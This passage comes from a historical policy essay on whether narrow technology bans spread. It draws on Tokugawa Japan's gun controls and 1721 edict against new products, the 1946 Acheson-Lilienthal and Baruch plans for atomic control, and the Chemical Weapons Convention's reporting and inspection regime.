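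Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account since the 1980s. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, gathers their evidence, much of it from official counts. Villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, a territory under its own lord, had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, a period when Perrin says guns were disappearing. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors only 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 hunting guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. After some 14,000 villagers rose against their lords in 1637, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the survivors, but his successor returned them in 1639.

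Farmers used these guns against the boar and deer that ate their crops, and seldom against people. Enomoto attributes this restraint to the end of the civil wars and to rules about use. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to wipe out any village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other, and villagers who brought guns to a protest fired them as signals. Each village decided who could be trusted with a gun, and one man lost his because his neighbours thought him selfish.

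Peace probably also explains why nobody improved the gun. The Japanese knew of flintlocks, which fire without a burning fuse, from 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to Yoshimune in 1721, but flintlocks remained gifts and curiosities. But peace does not explain when production fell. Sakai, the other main gun-making centre, still made 3,883 guns in 1653, almost forty years after the last great siege of the civil wars. The steepest declines came after the shogunate restricted guns around Edo in 1657 and extended licensing to the whole country in the 1680s. By 1700 Sakai was making a few hundred a year at most. Its smiths could not take private orders until 1746, so villagers bought from unlicensed local makers. The controls seem to have reduced lawful manufacture far more than ownership. Japan's transport and tourism ministry (MLIT) gives both causes in *Guns as Status Symbols*, writing that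 peace lowered demand and harsh restrictions made muskets rare enough to become marks of rank.

Perrin also wrote that "a no-growth economy is perfectly compatible with a prosperous and civilized life", and thought that the Japanese had proved it. The historian Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, a review of the book, could not see how the episode proved that. Watt was right, because a country can give up one weapon while its farmers, printers and doctors go on improving their methods. The edict of 1721 is better evidence about a general halt.

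### The edict against new products

The Japan Patent Office's *A History of System of Industrial Property Rights* calls the edict the "Law for New Items" and gives its purpose as ensuring "that absolutely no new types of products would be manufactured". It attributes the law to the period's tendency to abhor new things. World IP Review's *An interview with Tetsuhiro Hosono* (2010) describes the edict as a prohibition on inventing, meant to preserve feudal authority by keeping anyone from developing things that might dramatically improve people's lives.

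Aoki gives a narrower explanation, that Yoshimune wanted to curb excessive consumption and discouraged innovation as a side effect. This fits the rest of Yoshimune's record better. He had relaxed the book ban only a year earlier, and he paid scholars and craftsmen to find ways of producing silk, sugar and ginseng at home because these were Japan's three largest imports. A ruler who wanted to stop the growth of knowledge would probably not have done either. The edict restricted an extremely broad range of goods for sale, but it did not stop research.

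The reach of the edict against new products is harder to establish. The historian Park (朴) explains in *近世前期における「倹約令」の全国的展開とその特質*, a study of earlier frugality edicts, that some of the shogunate's laws covered the whole country and others only the shogun's own lands. Lords saw nationwide laws as interference in their domains and applied some more carefully than others. They had to take the ban on Christianity seriously because the shogunate treated it as basic national policy. A rule about shop goods probably mattered less to them.

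In the towns, the shogunate used trade associations to detect attempts to innovate, Aoki reports. It began to authorise them in 1721, according to the Samurai Archives' online timeline *1721*. Members had their own reasons to help, since they paid a tax for their privileges and a new product could take their customers. But other rules from the same year had little force, and lords widely exceeded the limits on the size of their processions to Edo.

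By 1823 officials were openly approving an invention, when Edo's city office granted a man named Sayei the exclusive right to sell a water pump he had built. The pump did in two hours a job that used to need 50 men. Aoki thinks Sayei probably bought the right by paying tax, so the office would have been raising money rather than trying to reward invention, but other inventors could still hope for the same treatment.

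### What advanced and what fell behind

Agriculture advanced steadily, with official support. Writers travelled the country collecting farmers' methods and published them in widely distributed books. The shogunate gave a fishmonger's son an official post to research sweet potatoes. Printers were selling full-colour woodblock prints by 1765. In 1774 a group of physicians published a Japanese translation of a Dutch anatomy textbook, and in 1796 Hosokawa Yorinao published a manual for building clockwork dolls, including one that served tea.

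The inventor Hiraga Gennai, born in 1728, worked entirely under the edict. He made and sold pedometers and thermometers, and built 15 electric generators after studying a broken Western one, though he found few buyers. He also organised a series of public exhibitions of medicinal products, which grew from 180 items in 1757 to 1,800 in 1762. Such exhibitions would have been hard to run if the edict had been seriously enforced.

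Guns and ocean-going ships, by contrast, hardly changed. In these two fields, the shogunate had removed most of the customers as well as restricting the makers. Farmers who used guns to frighten boar were content with their grandfathers' muskets, and lords who displayed guns in processions wanted better decoration rather than faster fire. The edict of 1721 cannot have caused much of this, because both fields had already been under tight control for about a century. No one can count the goods that craftsmen decided not to make because of the edict, so how much innovation it prevented is unknown.

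### How the controls spread

The gun controls spread upstream from muskets to gunpowder, ammunition and the smiths' freedom to travel. The censorship of books spread in a similar way, as a measure against a religion also kept out mathematics. Fearing revolt, the shogunate also restricted bridges and horse-drawn vehicles, which made it harder to move goods in bulk. Aoki points out that this would have slowed the spread of knowledge, because craftsmen learned new techniques by taking apart products from elsewhere. Other trades therefore lost an input, although the gun controls themselves deprived them of little.

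Takahashi Korekiyo, the first head of the Patent Office, gave some testimony of a chilling effect in a memorandum on the office's future policy, *特許局将来の方針に関する意見の大要*. Because the law forbade foreign trade, he wrote, people had made a habit of rejecting everything foreign, useful or not, as if smashing jewels along with stones. He was born in 1854, after the seclusion had begun to break down, and he was arguing for new institutions, so he had reason to make the old ones look bad. But the habit he describes went beyond what the law required, as a chilling effect would.

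Within about a year, the trade associations that regulated commerce had also become a means of censorship. In 1722, according to the Samurai Archives' *1722*, the shogunate set rules for the publishers' guilds that listed forbidden subjects and required the real names of authors and publishers. A stricter ban on news-sheets had little effect, according to the same timeline.

The Tokugawa case shows no tightening of thresholds. The shogunate loosened its numerical limit on ships for merchants, and Yoshimune relaxed the rules on books and on farmers' use of live ammunition. The edict of 1721 also did not grow out of the narrower bans. The shogunate issued it more than a century after the first gun controls and, according to Aoki, out of a separate worry about spending.

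The bans could stay narrow partly because the shogunate could tolerate many violations. Historians estimate that 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation, and the true number may have been higher. Inspectors searching for unregistered guns in the 1830s mostly registered what they found and did not punish the owners. The shogunate could survive a few thousand hidden muskets, but a world authority could not be as lenient about a weapon that could destroy civilisation.

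### Rivals inside and outside Japan

The shogunate was also much weaker at home than a world authority would need to be. Lords governed their own domains, and many only pretended to enforce edicts they disliked. In 1675 the shogunate had to repeat a gun-licensing order it had issued in 1661.

The domains also competed with one another. They needed money for castle repairs, canals and the journeys to Edo that the shogunate demanded, so many became the sole sellers of their local specialities outside the domain. This gave them a reason to make those products better and cheaper. The Nanbu domain brought in outside experts to learn how to make sake, and Matsue did the same for paper. Domains also guarded their own secrets, and one traveller came upon the severed head of a man who had let outsiders into a mine. Bostrom suggested that a world authority could keep a variety of regions to avoid stagnation,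 and the domains provided a similar variety, although the shogunate had not planned it. They could not compete in weapons or ocean-going ships, and those technologies did not advance.

In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with warships and demanded that Japan open to trade. The shogunate lifted its ban on large ships the same year. Some Japanese writers had urged it since at least 1825 to adopt foreign weapons, with little success. Now it was too short of money to rearm the country itself and had to let the domains do so. In 1868 an alliance led by two of them, Satsuma and Choshu, overthrew it. The new government removed the controls on trade. The Japan Patent Office's *明治初期からの産業財産権制度の歩み* (2018) describes a temporary disorder of shoddy goods and imitations then. The government passed a patent law in 1871, suspended it the next year because few people understood it, and passed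 a lasting one in 1885.

Foreign pressure thus ended an arrangement that reformers inside Japan had failed to change, and a world authority would face no such pressure. Japan could also catch up quickly because other countries had kept inventing while it stood still in guns and ships. It bought their machines, hired their engineers and copied their laws. If a world authority had held back the same fields everywhere, its successors would have had to invent the missing technology themselves.

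## The 1946 plan for a world atomic authority

No world authority has ever enforced a ban on a technology, but in early 1946 five consultants to the US State Department worked out in detail how one might do so for atomic energy. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company, led the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and the other three were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical firms. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report because Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee that the consultants advised. Atomic Archive has the full text online as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

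The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own and run all dangerous atomic activities. Countries, companies and universities could do other atomic work, mostly under licence. The plan amounted to a targeted ban for everyone except the Authority, which would mine uranium, make plutonium and even study atomic explosives. The consultants thought that a body that only policed others would soon know too little to recognise a new danger, and that good scientists would not want to work for it.

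### Forbidding the act, whatever the motive

The consultants first considered letting each country develop atomic energy if it promised not to build bombs and accepted inspections. They rejected this because most steps towards a power station are also steps towards a bomb, so an inspector at a uranium mine would have to judge what the owner meant to do with the ore. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, lists their other objections. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards, and the large number of foreign officials this required would be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others". Countries that suspected one another would also have a strong motive to cheat first.

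Giving the Authority a monopoly removes the need to judge motives. If only the Authority may mine uranium or run reactors that make plutonium, anyone else's mine or reactor is a "red light", in the words of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, whatever the owner plans to do with it. A government that wanted bombs would have to hide a series of illegal operations, and the consultants thought this impossible on any scale that mattered.

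The plan deliberately used upstream extension. By taking over the early steps completely, the Authority could leave most later work almost alone, and the consultants expected it to need large-scale inspection only for raw materials. The method depended on a peculiarity of atomic energy, which nobody knew how to release without uranium. The consultants also believed that geologists could keep track of the useful deposits. Wu notes that prospectors later found uranium where nobody had expected it in 1946.

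### The test of danger

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve one of three problems:

1. obtaining the raw materials;
2. producing plutonium or uranium-235 in suitable quality and quantity;
3. using those materials to make weapons.

Uranium-235 is the rare form, or isotope, of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and reactors make plutonium from the common isotope, uranium-238. The consultants considered a plant dangerous if it solved one of these problems as it stood, or if its operators could make it do so with subtle alterations, even if a bomb-maker would also need several other plants. They made an exception for quantities that were small compared with what a weapon requires.

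By this test, the Authority would take over four kinds of work. It alone would prospect for, mine and refine uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium, another possible source of fuel. It alone would enrich uranium, which means raising the proportion of uranium-235. It would run all the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it, and it would do all research on atomic explosives.

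Other people could use radioactive tracers, which doctors and chemists follow through a body or a reaction, without safety restrictions. Universities could run small research reactors if they ran at low power and used denatured fuel. Denatured fuel is mixed with another isotope of the same element, so that it still works in a reactor but makes a poor bomb. Chemical methods cannot separate the two because isotopes of the same element react alike.

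Large power reactors running on denatured fuel were the borderline case. The consultants considered plants of 100,000 to 1 million kilowatts safe if the Authority checked their design and operation. The design would have to leave no room for uranium or thorium, which the reactor could turn into new bomb material. A government that seized such a plant would have to shut it down, remove the radioactive waste and the denaturant from the fuel, and build weapons factories. The consultants thought this might take two or three years, giving other countries time to respond.

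The consultants could have avoided drawing a line by giving the Authority a total monopoly, but they gave several reasons not to. A monopoly would upset industry, in the United States as elsewhere, and its restrictions would irritate people until they stopped supporting the security measures too. It would also bring back some of the suspicion and deceit that the consultants expected from inspection. The fields left open were among those likely to produce useful results soonest. Outside scientists would also keep the Authority's own experts in touch with new work and counteract "bureaucratic inbreeding". This last argument resembles Bostrom's hope that a singleton could preserve variety within itself, but it is more concrete, because the outsiders would be competent to tell the Authority that it had drawn the line in the wrong place.

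### Why half of atomic power would stay a monopoly

The plan left less open to nations than its lists of safe and dangerous activities suggest. Safe power reactors could not make their own fuel, so the Authority would have to make it in dangerous reactors, whose heat could also generate electricity. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from safe reactors would require about one kilowatt from dangerous ones.

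The physics behind the estimate is fairly simple. An atom that splits releases two or three neutrons. One of these has to split another atom to keep the reaction going, some escape or go to waste, and roughly one is left to turn an atom of uranium-238 into plutonium. A production reactor therefore makes about one atom of new fuel for each atom it splits, and the new atom later releases about as much energy in a safe reactor as the old one did. If a production reactor makes *r* atoms of new fuel for each atom it splits, the Authority's share of all atomic power is:

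1 / (1 + *r*)

With *r* at 1 the share is a half. If *r* were only 0.5, it would be two-thirds.

An organisation set up to prevent bombs would thus have become the world's largest atomic power company without anybody widening its mandate. It would have sold electricity inside the countries it policed, and it would have had to spread its plants so that no country gained a military advantage by seizing those on its soil, even if another site needed the power more. The consultants listed these as hard questions for the Authority to settle. Private power stations were permitted, but they could not have started for several years because their denatured fuel had to come from the Authority's plants, so they too depended on how fast the Authority worked.

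### The line moves

The consultants wrote that the boundary between dangerous and safe work "will not stay fixed", and in the report's summary of the plan they added that it "may shift from time to time in either direction". They thought that only an agency able to keep re-examining the boundary would deserve confidence. They also asked how the Authority could withdraw an activity from countries already carrying it out if a discovery showed that it was dangerous. They offered no procedure for this, but believed that somebody could devise one.

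Denaturing was the weakest part of the line between dangerous and safe activities, and doubts about it surfaced within days. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, convened twelve of its scientists, including Oppenheimer, to correct public misunderstanding. The State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) includes their statement of 9 April 1946. They thought denaturing would be useful as one part of a wider system but could not remove the danger of atomic war alone. With some materials, it would only make a bomb much weaker. Building a plant to remove the denaturant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If a country already had a secret plant, however, other countries could not count on even one year's warning.

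The problem was plutonium. In 1944 Los Alamos scientists found that plutonium from a reactor always contains some plutonium-240, an isotope that gives off stray neutrons. These can start the chain reaction too early, so that the bomb blows itself apart before most of the material has split. The discovery forced the laboratory to abandon one of its two bomb designs. According to *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons* (Jones, 2018), this led people to believe that enough plutonium-240 would make plutonium useless for weapons. Fuel stays in power reactors long enough to build up a lot of plutonium-240, so their plutonium seemed to be already denatured.

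The US government learned that this was wrong long before it said so publicly. It tested a bomb made with such plutonium in 1962, and in 1970 J. Carson Mark, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, warned in general terms that people had exaggerated the protection. By then other countries were buying reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Japan bought one from France in 1971, France agreed to sell another to Pakistan in 1974, and West Germany agreed to sell one to Brazil in 1975. The Germans defended their sale by arguing that plutonium from power reactors would not make effective weapons.

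In September 1976 a research team that included Jones and was led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter found two declassified memos from 1945. One showed that even if the Nagasaki bomb had gone off at the worst moment, it would have yielded about one kiloton, roughly a sixteenth of the Hiroshima explosion. Officials first tried to reclassify the memos. When that failed, they arranged briefings that November, at which a weapons scientist called plutonium-240 "a complication, but not a preventative". The government announced the 1962 test in July 1977.

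Some experts still disagree. The physicist Alexander DeVolpi has argued that plutonium from heavily used fuel is, for practical purposes, "effectively demilitarized", and parts of the nuclear industry have denied that the 1962 test used genuine reactor-grade material. Jones has argued against the industry's position for most of his career, so he is not a neutral historian of it. But the National Academy of Sciences' *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium*, a 1994 study by some of the most experienced American weapons experts, also concluded that bomb-makers could use virtually any mixture of plutonium isotopes, though some are much less convenient.

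Most power reactors burn uranium, so they make plutonium as they run. As long as plutonium-240 seemed to spoil that plutonium for bombs, the reactors could count as safe. Once it no longer seemed to, nearly every power reactor met the consultants' 1946 definition of a dangerous plant. An Authority that applied its own test consistently would have had to take over almost all of atomic power instead of half, and take reactors away from the countries that had built them.

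The safeguard failed for plutonium, one of the two bomb materials, but worked better for uranium. Ordinary power stations use fuel with about 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, which nobody can make into a bomb without enriching it further.

Without the Authority, governments moved the line between permitted and banned activities. Plutonium in used fuel is mixed with intensely radioactive waste, so a bomb-maker needs a reprocessing plant to extract it. Wohlstetter's team therefore recommended banning those plants, but not reactors, in countries without nuclear weapons. The team also realised that a country could easily extract plutonium from fresh fuel made with it. Jones calculates that one reactor load of this fuel can contain more than 700 kilograms of plutonium, enough for over a hundred weapons, so he wants the ban to cover plutonium fuel as well. Each extension addressed a technical way around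 the previous ban, and none required banning ordinary nuclear power.

### What Baruch changed, and why the plan failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier with many admirers in Congress, to present the American proposal at the United Nations. Baruch resented the idea of merely presenting the consultants' plan, and he changed it in several places in his speech of 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive reproduces as *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

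Baruch's largest addition was punishment. The consultants had designed a warning system. One of them had imagined a ruler seizing a plant and taking about a year to remove the denaturant, during which other countries would go to war with him. Baruch thought this too weak, since the warning might be as short as three months. He wanted fixed penalties for listed offences, and he insisted that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues all opposed the idea as unworkable.

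Baruch also weakened the proposed monopoly over uranium mining. Fred Searls, a mining engineer on his staff, doubted that anybody could manage all the world's uranium, and mining executives lobbied against international ownership. Baruch chose the vaguer word "dominion", which could mean licensing and inspecting mines that others owned. This made the plan somewhat less simple, because under the original any private mine was proof of a breach. He still allowed the line between dangerous and safe work to be moved, but told the delegates that denaturing "seems to have been overestimated by the public as a safety measure".

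The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order on 19 June. Countries would first sign a treaty outlawing atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months, and then discuss how to check compliance. The United States would not give up its bombs until controls were working. Gromyko also refused to surrender the veto, and he called international ownership of atomic plants "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would interfere in countries' internal affairs. On 31 December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Department of Energy's *International Control* calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947". Talks continued until November 1949, two months after the world learned that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

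A better draft would probably not have saved the plan. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Soviet Union was already building its bomb with information that spies had taken from Los Alamos. Documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that agreement was possible or desirable. The Americans, who had sent most of their army home, were just as unwilling to give up the bomb, their main military advantage, on trust.

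The quarrel was about ownership, timing and the veto. Wu finds that denaturing never became a major issue in the talks, so nobody learned whether governments would have accepted the consultants' division of the field. The world later adopted roughly the system the consultants had advised against, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, mainly inspects plants that countries own. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, which is more than the consultants hoped for but, as AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out, far fewer than could have built them.

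### Did weapons controls hold back nuclear power?

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that nuclear power would supply 55.8 per cent of American electricity by 2000. Nuclear power has supplied about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. If controls on weapons caused the shortfall, nuclear power would be a strong example of a narrow ban that stifled a whole civil industry.

The controls affected civil power mainly through its fuel. In October 1976, President Ford announced that the United States would not reprocess fuel commercially unless the world could overcome the risk of spreading weapons (Ford, 1976, *Statement on Nuclear Policy*). His advisers had all wanted some change but disagreed about how much weight to give energy supply, according to an options paper published by the State Department. President Carter went further in 1977. He deferred reprocessing indefinitely and restructured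 the programme for breeders, reactors that make more fuel than they burn and need reprocessing to recover it, according to an American policy note in a British Foreign Office file (*Pages 7-8 from FCO 66928*, 1977).

Neither president was trying to restrain nuclear power in general. Ford wanted more of it, without reprocessing, according to a White House summary of his decisions, and Carter's policy expanded production of ordinary reactor fuel. Abroad, American officials also concentrated on reprocessing plants. The State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* shows that they pressed South Korea to abandon the one it planned to buy from France. The French sale to Pakistan and the German sale to Brazil were never completed.

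The timing is also evidence against the weapons explanation. American power companies ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975, a year before Ford's announcement. President Reagan lifted the ban on commercial reprocessing in 1981, but no company built a reprocessing plant for decades afterwards, because fresh uranium was cheaper than recycled plutonium.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how technologies develop, blames domestic safety rules. It argues that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, created in 1975, tightened its requirements until new plants were no longer profitable. The group also thinks that American rules slowed reactor research elsewhere, because centres of invention are hard to move. As evidence it cites two recent Chinese reactors, one based on an American experiment of the 1960s and the other on a German reactor that started in 1967. Engineers may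 also have returned to these old designs because nobody had money to develop them further, which weakens this evidence.

Safety rules were expensive, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to more of them, but they explain only part of the collapse. American demand for electricity had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, and after the oil shock of 1973 growth fell to less than 3 per cent. Companies had ordered plants to meet demand that never came, and they cancelled many coal plants too. High interest rates then added heavily to the cost of anything that took ten years to build. It is hard to separate construction costs from regulation completely, because builders have to redo work when the rules change halfway through a project. Costs have also risen far above estimates under other regulators. Flamanville 3, the newest reactor in France, started up twelve years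 late and cost about four times its original estimate.

Comparing countries helps to separate these causes, since some accepted strict limits on enrichment and reprocessing and others did not.

| Country | Enrichment and reprocessing | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Enriches uranium; barred commercial reprocessing from 1977 to 1981 | About 20% of electricity since the late 1980s |
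| France | Does both | Grew from under 10% of electricity in the early 1970s to about 75% by 1990 |
| South Korea | Does neither commercially | About 30% of electricity; exports reactors |
| United Arab Emirates | Gave up both in a 2009 agreement with the United States | Four reactors finished between 2020 and 2024, supplying about 25% |
| Germany | Enriches uranium | Closed its last reactors in 2023 |
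| India | Does both, but most suppliers refused to trade with it until 2008 | About 3% of electricity |

South Korea and the United Arab Emirates did without enrichment and reprocessing, bought enriched fuel abroad and built reactors at a steady pace. Germany kept its enrichment plant but shut its reactors because voters and governments had turned against them. Japan had more freedom to reprocess than almost any other country without nuclear weapons, but it switched off all its reactors after the Fukushima accident. Access to the restricted technologies therefore made little difference to whether a country kept its nuclear industry. Public opinion, government support and construction costs seem to have mattered much more.

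India is the best evidence that weapons controls can hold back civil nuclear power. After it tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, most exporters stopped selling it reactors and fuel. By 2007 its nuclear power stations were running well below capacity because they were short of uranium. But this was the effect of a trade embargo on a country that had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The embargo was also only part of the cause, because nuclear power still supplied only about 3 per cent of India's electricity more than fifteen years after the embargo ended.

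Controls on weapons did end some smaller civil projects. In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers wanted to dig canals with nuclear explosions, and the American Project Orion studied a spaceship propelled by a series of them. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space forbade Orion's explosions. It also made nuclear excavation very hard, since fallout could not legally cross a border. Because these projects depended on nuclear explosions, more careful drafting of the treaty could not have saved them.

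AI Impacts concludes from American nuclear power that one industry can stop growing for decades while the rest of society carries on. It accepts that the lost reactors probably slowed economic growth. The damage might have spread, because almost every other industry uses electricity, but power companies burned coal and gas instead. Factories and laboratories kept their supply, but burning those fuels made the air dirtier and released carbon dioxide that reactors would not have produced.

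## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the chemical industry

Governments could concentrate their nuclear controls on a few scarce materials, but factories use many ingredients of chemical weapons to make inks, pesticides and plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention is therefore a hard test of whether a ban on one class of weapons also restricts ordinary work. It took effect on 29 April 1997 and bars its 193 member countries from developing, making, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check that they comply. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, reports that members have destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of weapons they declared.

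The Chemical Weapons Convention has spread into ordinary chemistry in that thousands of plants that have nothing to do with weapons now report under it. But its negotiators planned this from the start, and as far as anyone can measure, the treaty has prevented very little lawful chemistry.

### A ban that depends on purpose

Article II of the treaty, as published by the OPCW, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, regardless of its origin or how it is made. A precursor is an ingredient used at any stage in making a toxic chemical. Toxic chemicals and precursors count as chemical weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose.

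The permitted purposes cover industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work. They also cover protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement (including riot control) and military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as burning poisonous rocket fuel. A waterworks may therefore keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect its supply, but an army that puts the same chlorine into bombs has made a chemical weapon.

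Unlike the 1946 atomic plan, this rule requires inspectors to judge motives. The atomic plan banned the dangerous activity outright, but a ban on handling poisons would have closed much of the chemical industry. The chemical negotiators accepted that inspectors would have to judge motives and made this easier with the test of types and quantities, since inspectors can count drums and compare them with a company's orders.

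The definition also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet, so a weapon-maker cannot escape the ban by altering a molecule. Such a broad definition could have severely discouraged legitimate work if companies had to guess whether officials would accept their reasons for holding each chemical. The treaty reduces the guessing with lists and numerical limits, so a company knows in advance what it has to report.

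### Three lists and a fourth group

The convention lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, most of them developed as weapons. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that could help to make a weapon but have some lawful uses, and that industry does not produce in large quantities. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that could also help to make a weapon but that industry produces in bulk.

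A chemical can be a weapon without appearing on any of the convention's schedules. Listing a chemical in Schedule 2 or 3 mainly determines what companies report, where inspectors may go and which countries may trade in it. Listing in Schedule 1 also limits production. No country may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and it may use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons.

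The treaty also covers large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because somebody could convert their equipment to make weapons. "Organic" here includes nearly all carbon compounds. The rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site exclude plants that make only explosives or hydrocarbons such as petrol.

The OPCW (2025) counted the sites open to inspection at the end of 2024 and the visits its inspectors made that year. The table lists these counts beside the yearly thresholds.

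| Group | Report above | Inspectors may visit above | Sites open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, for research or medicine | 100 g | 100 g | 28 (including government protective facilities) | 11 (39%) |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 229 | 42 (18%) |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 374 | 10 (3%) |
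| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 4,441 | 137 (3%) |

Member countries have not lowered these thresholds since 1997, so the treaty shows no threshold tightening.

### What a maker of thiodiglycol has to do

Manufacturers use the solvent thiodiglycol in inks and textile dyeing. It is also a precursor of a chemical weapon, and Global Affairs Canada lists it as a controlled chemical. It belongs to the part of Schedule 2 with the highest thresholds.

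Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any site that makes, processes or consumes more than one tonne a year of a chemical listed in Part B of Schedule 2 must declare it, and inspectors may visit sites that handle more than ten tonnes. These thresholds apply to each of the past three years and to plans for the next, so a company cannot avoid a visit by pausing production for a few months. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces this part of the treaty as *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*.

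The company reports to its own government, which passes the declaration to the OPCW. The declaration covers the plant's location down to the building, its capacity, the amounts it made and exported, and the kinds of industry that bought the product. The government has to send each year's figures within 90 days of the end of that year, and the plans for the next year at least 60 days before it begins. If the company then adds an activity to its plans, the government has to declare the activity at least five days before it starts.

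Inspectors should make their first visit within a year of the first declaration, after giving the government at least 48 hours' notice. They may stay for up to 96 hours, or longer if both sides agree, and may make no more than two routine visits a year. They can follow the pipes from the storage tanks to the outside of the reaction vessels, look at the waste, read the records and take samples. They check that the plant is making no Schedule 1 chemicals, that its output matches its declaration and that nobody has diverted any of it. Much of this is accounting. If the company made 50 tonnes, sold 46 and has one left in its tanks, it must explain what happened to the other three.

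The company may sell the chemical only to buyers in member countries, which rules out Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. A dye works that uses three tonnes a year has to file its own declaration, but a firm that buys a weak mixture usually does not. In Britain, even a laboratory that uses a single bottle has to report it, because the government sets no minimum when it compiles national totals. According to the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which applies the treaty to American companies, a trader that only imports or exports the chemical reports to the bureau but cannot be inspected.

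The company never needs the OPCW's permission to make thiodiglycol, and the treaty does not limit how much it makes for lawful customers. It only has to file paperwork, accept occasional inspections and forgo exports to four countries.

### How far the inspectors reach

Of the 5,502 sites that countries had to declare at the end of 2024, 4,617 (84 per cent) made unlisted organic chemicals, which are not classed as likely weapons or ingredients for them. The convention therefore reaches upstream to thousands of plants, but only the duty to report and admit inspectors extends that far. This extension has also stayed within the limits that negotiators wrote into the original text.

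Supervision is also light. At the 2024 rate, inspectors would visit the average plant that makes unlisted chemicals about once every 32 years, and the average Schedule 2 site about once every five or six. The 200 industry inspections that year took 2,223 inspector-days on site, roughly a year's work for ten people. The inspectors reported no uncertainty about compliance, although they asked for more information in declarations after 108 visits and noted issues needing further attention after 11. On three other visits, incorrect declarations led them to plants they had no right to inspect.

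The OPCW's industry inspections have not returned to their pre-pandemic level, although its confirmation in July 2023 that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed freed inspectors who could have done more of them. The OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, about 80 a year during the pandemic and 200 in 2024. India's *Agenda Item 13* (2025), a statement on the budget, noted that only 210 were planned for 2026 and urged the OPCW to return to 241 in 2027.

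Limited funding explains much of the OPCW's modest size, since member governments have often refused to raise its budget in line with inflation. The Trench's *OPCW*, an overview of the members' 2021 conference, quotes then director-general Fernando Arias on a decade of lost purchasing power. India praised the 2026–27 budget for again staying within zero nominal growth. A world authority of the kind Bostrom describes would control taxation and could pay for its own expansion, so the OPCW's size is weak evidence of how such an authority would behave.

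In 2018 the OPCW's members expanded its mandate to include identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The change made the organisation more intrusive towards governments suspected of chemical attacks but added no duties for chemical companies.

### Laboratories, trade and costs

A laboratory may make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes without declaration or inspection under the treaty, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. A facility with government approval may make up to 10 kilograms for the same purposes. An industrial plant that cannot avoid producing a Schedule 1 chemical as a by-product does not count as a weapons factory if the chemical makes up no more than 3 per cent of its output, but it must make declarations and accept inspections.

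National laws can be stricter than the treaty. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero applies the treaty in Britain, where making, possessing or using a Schedule 1 chemical generally requires a licence. The department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) counts 11 organisations with such licences, two of which could produce the chemicals. Britain exempts some medical research to avoid unnecessary licensing.

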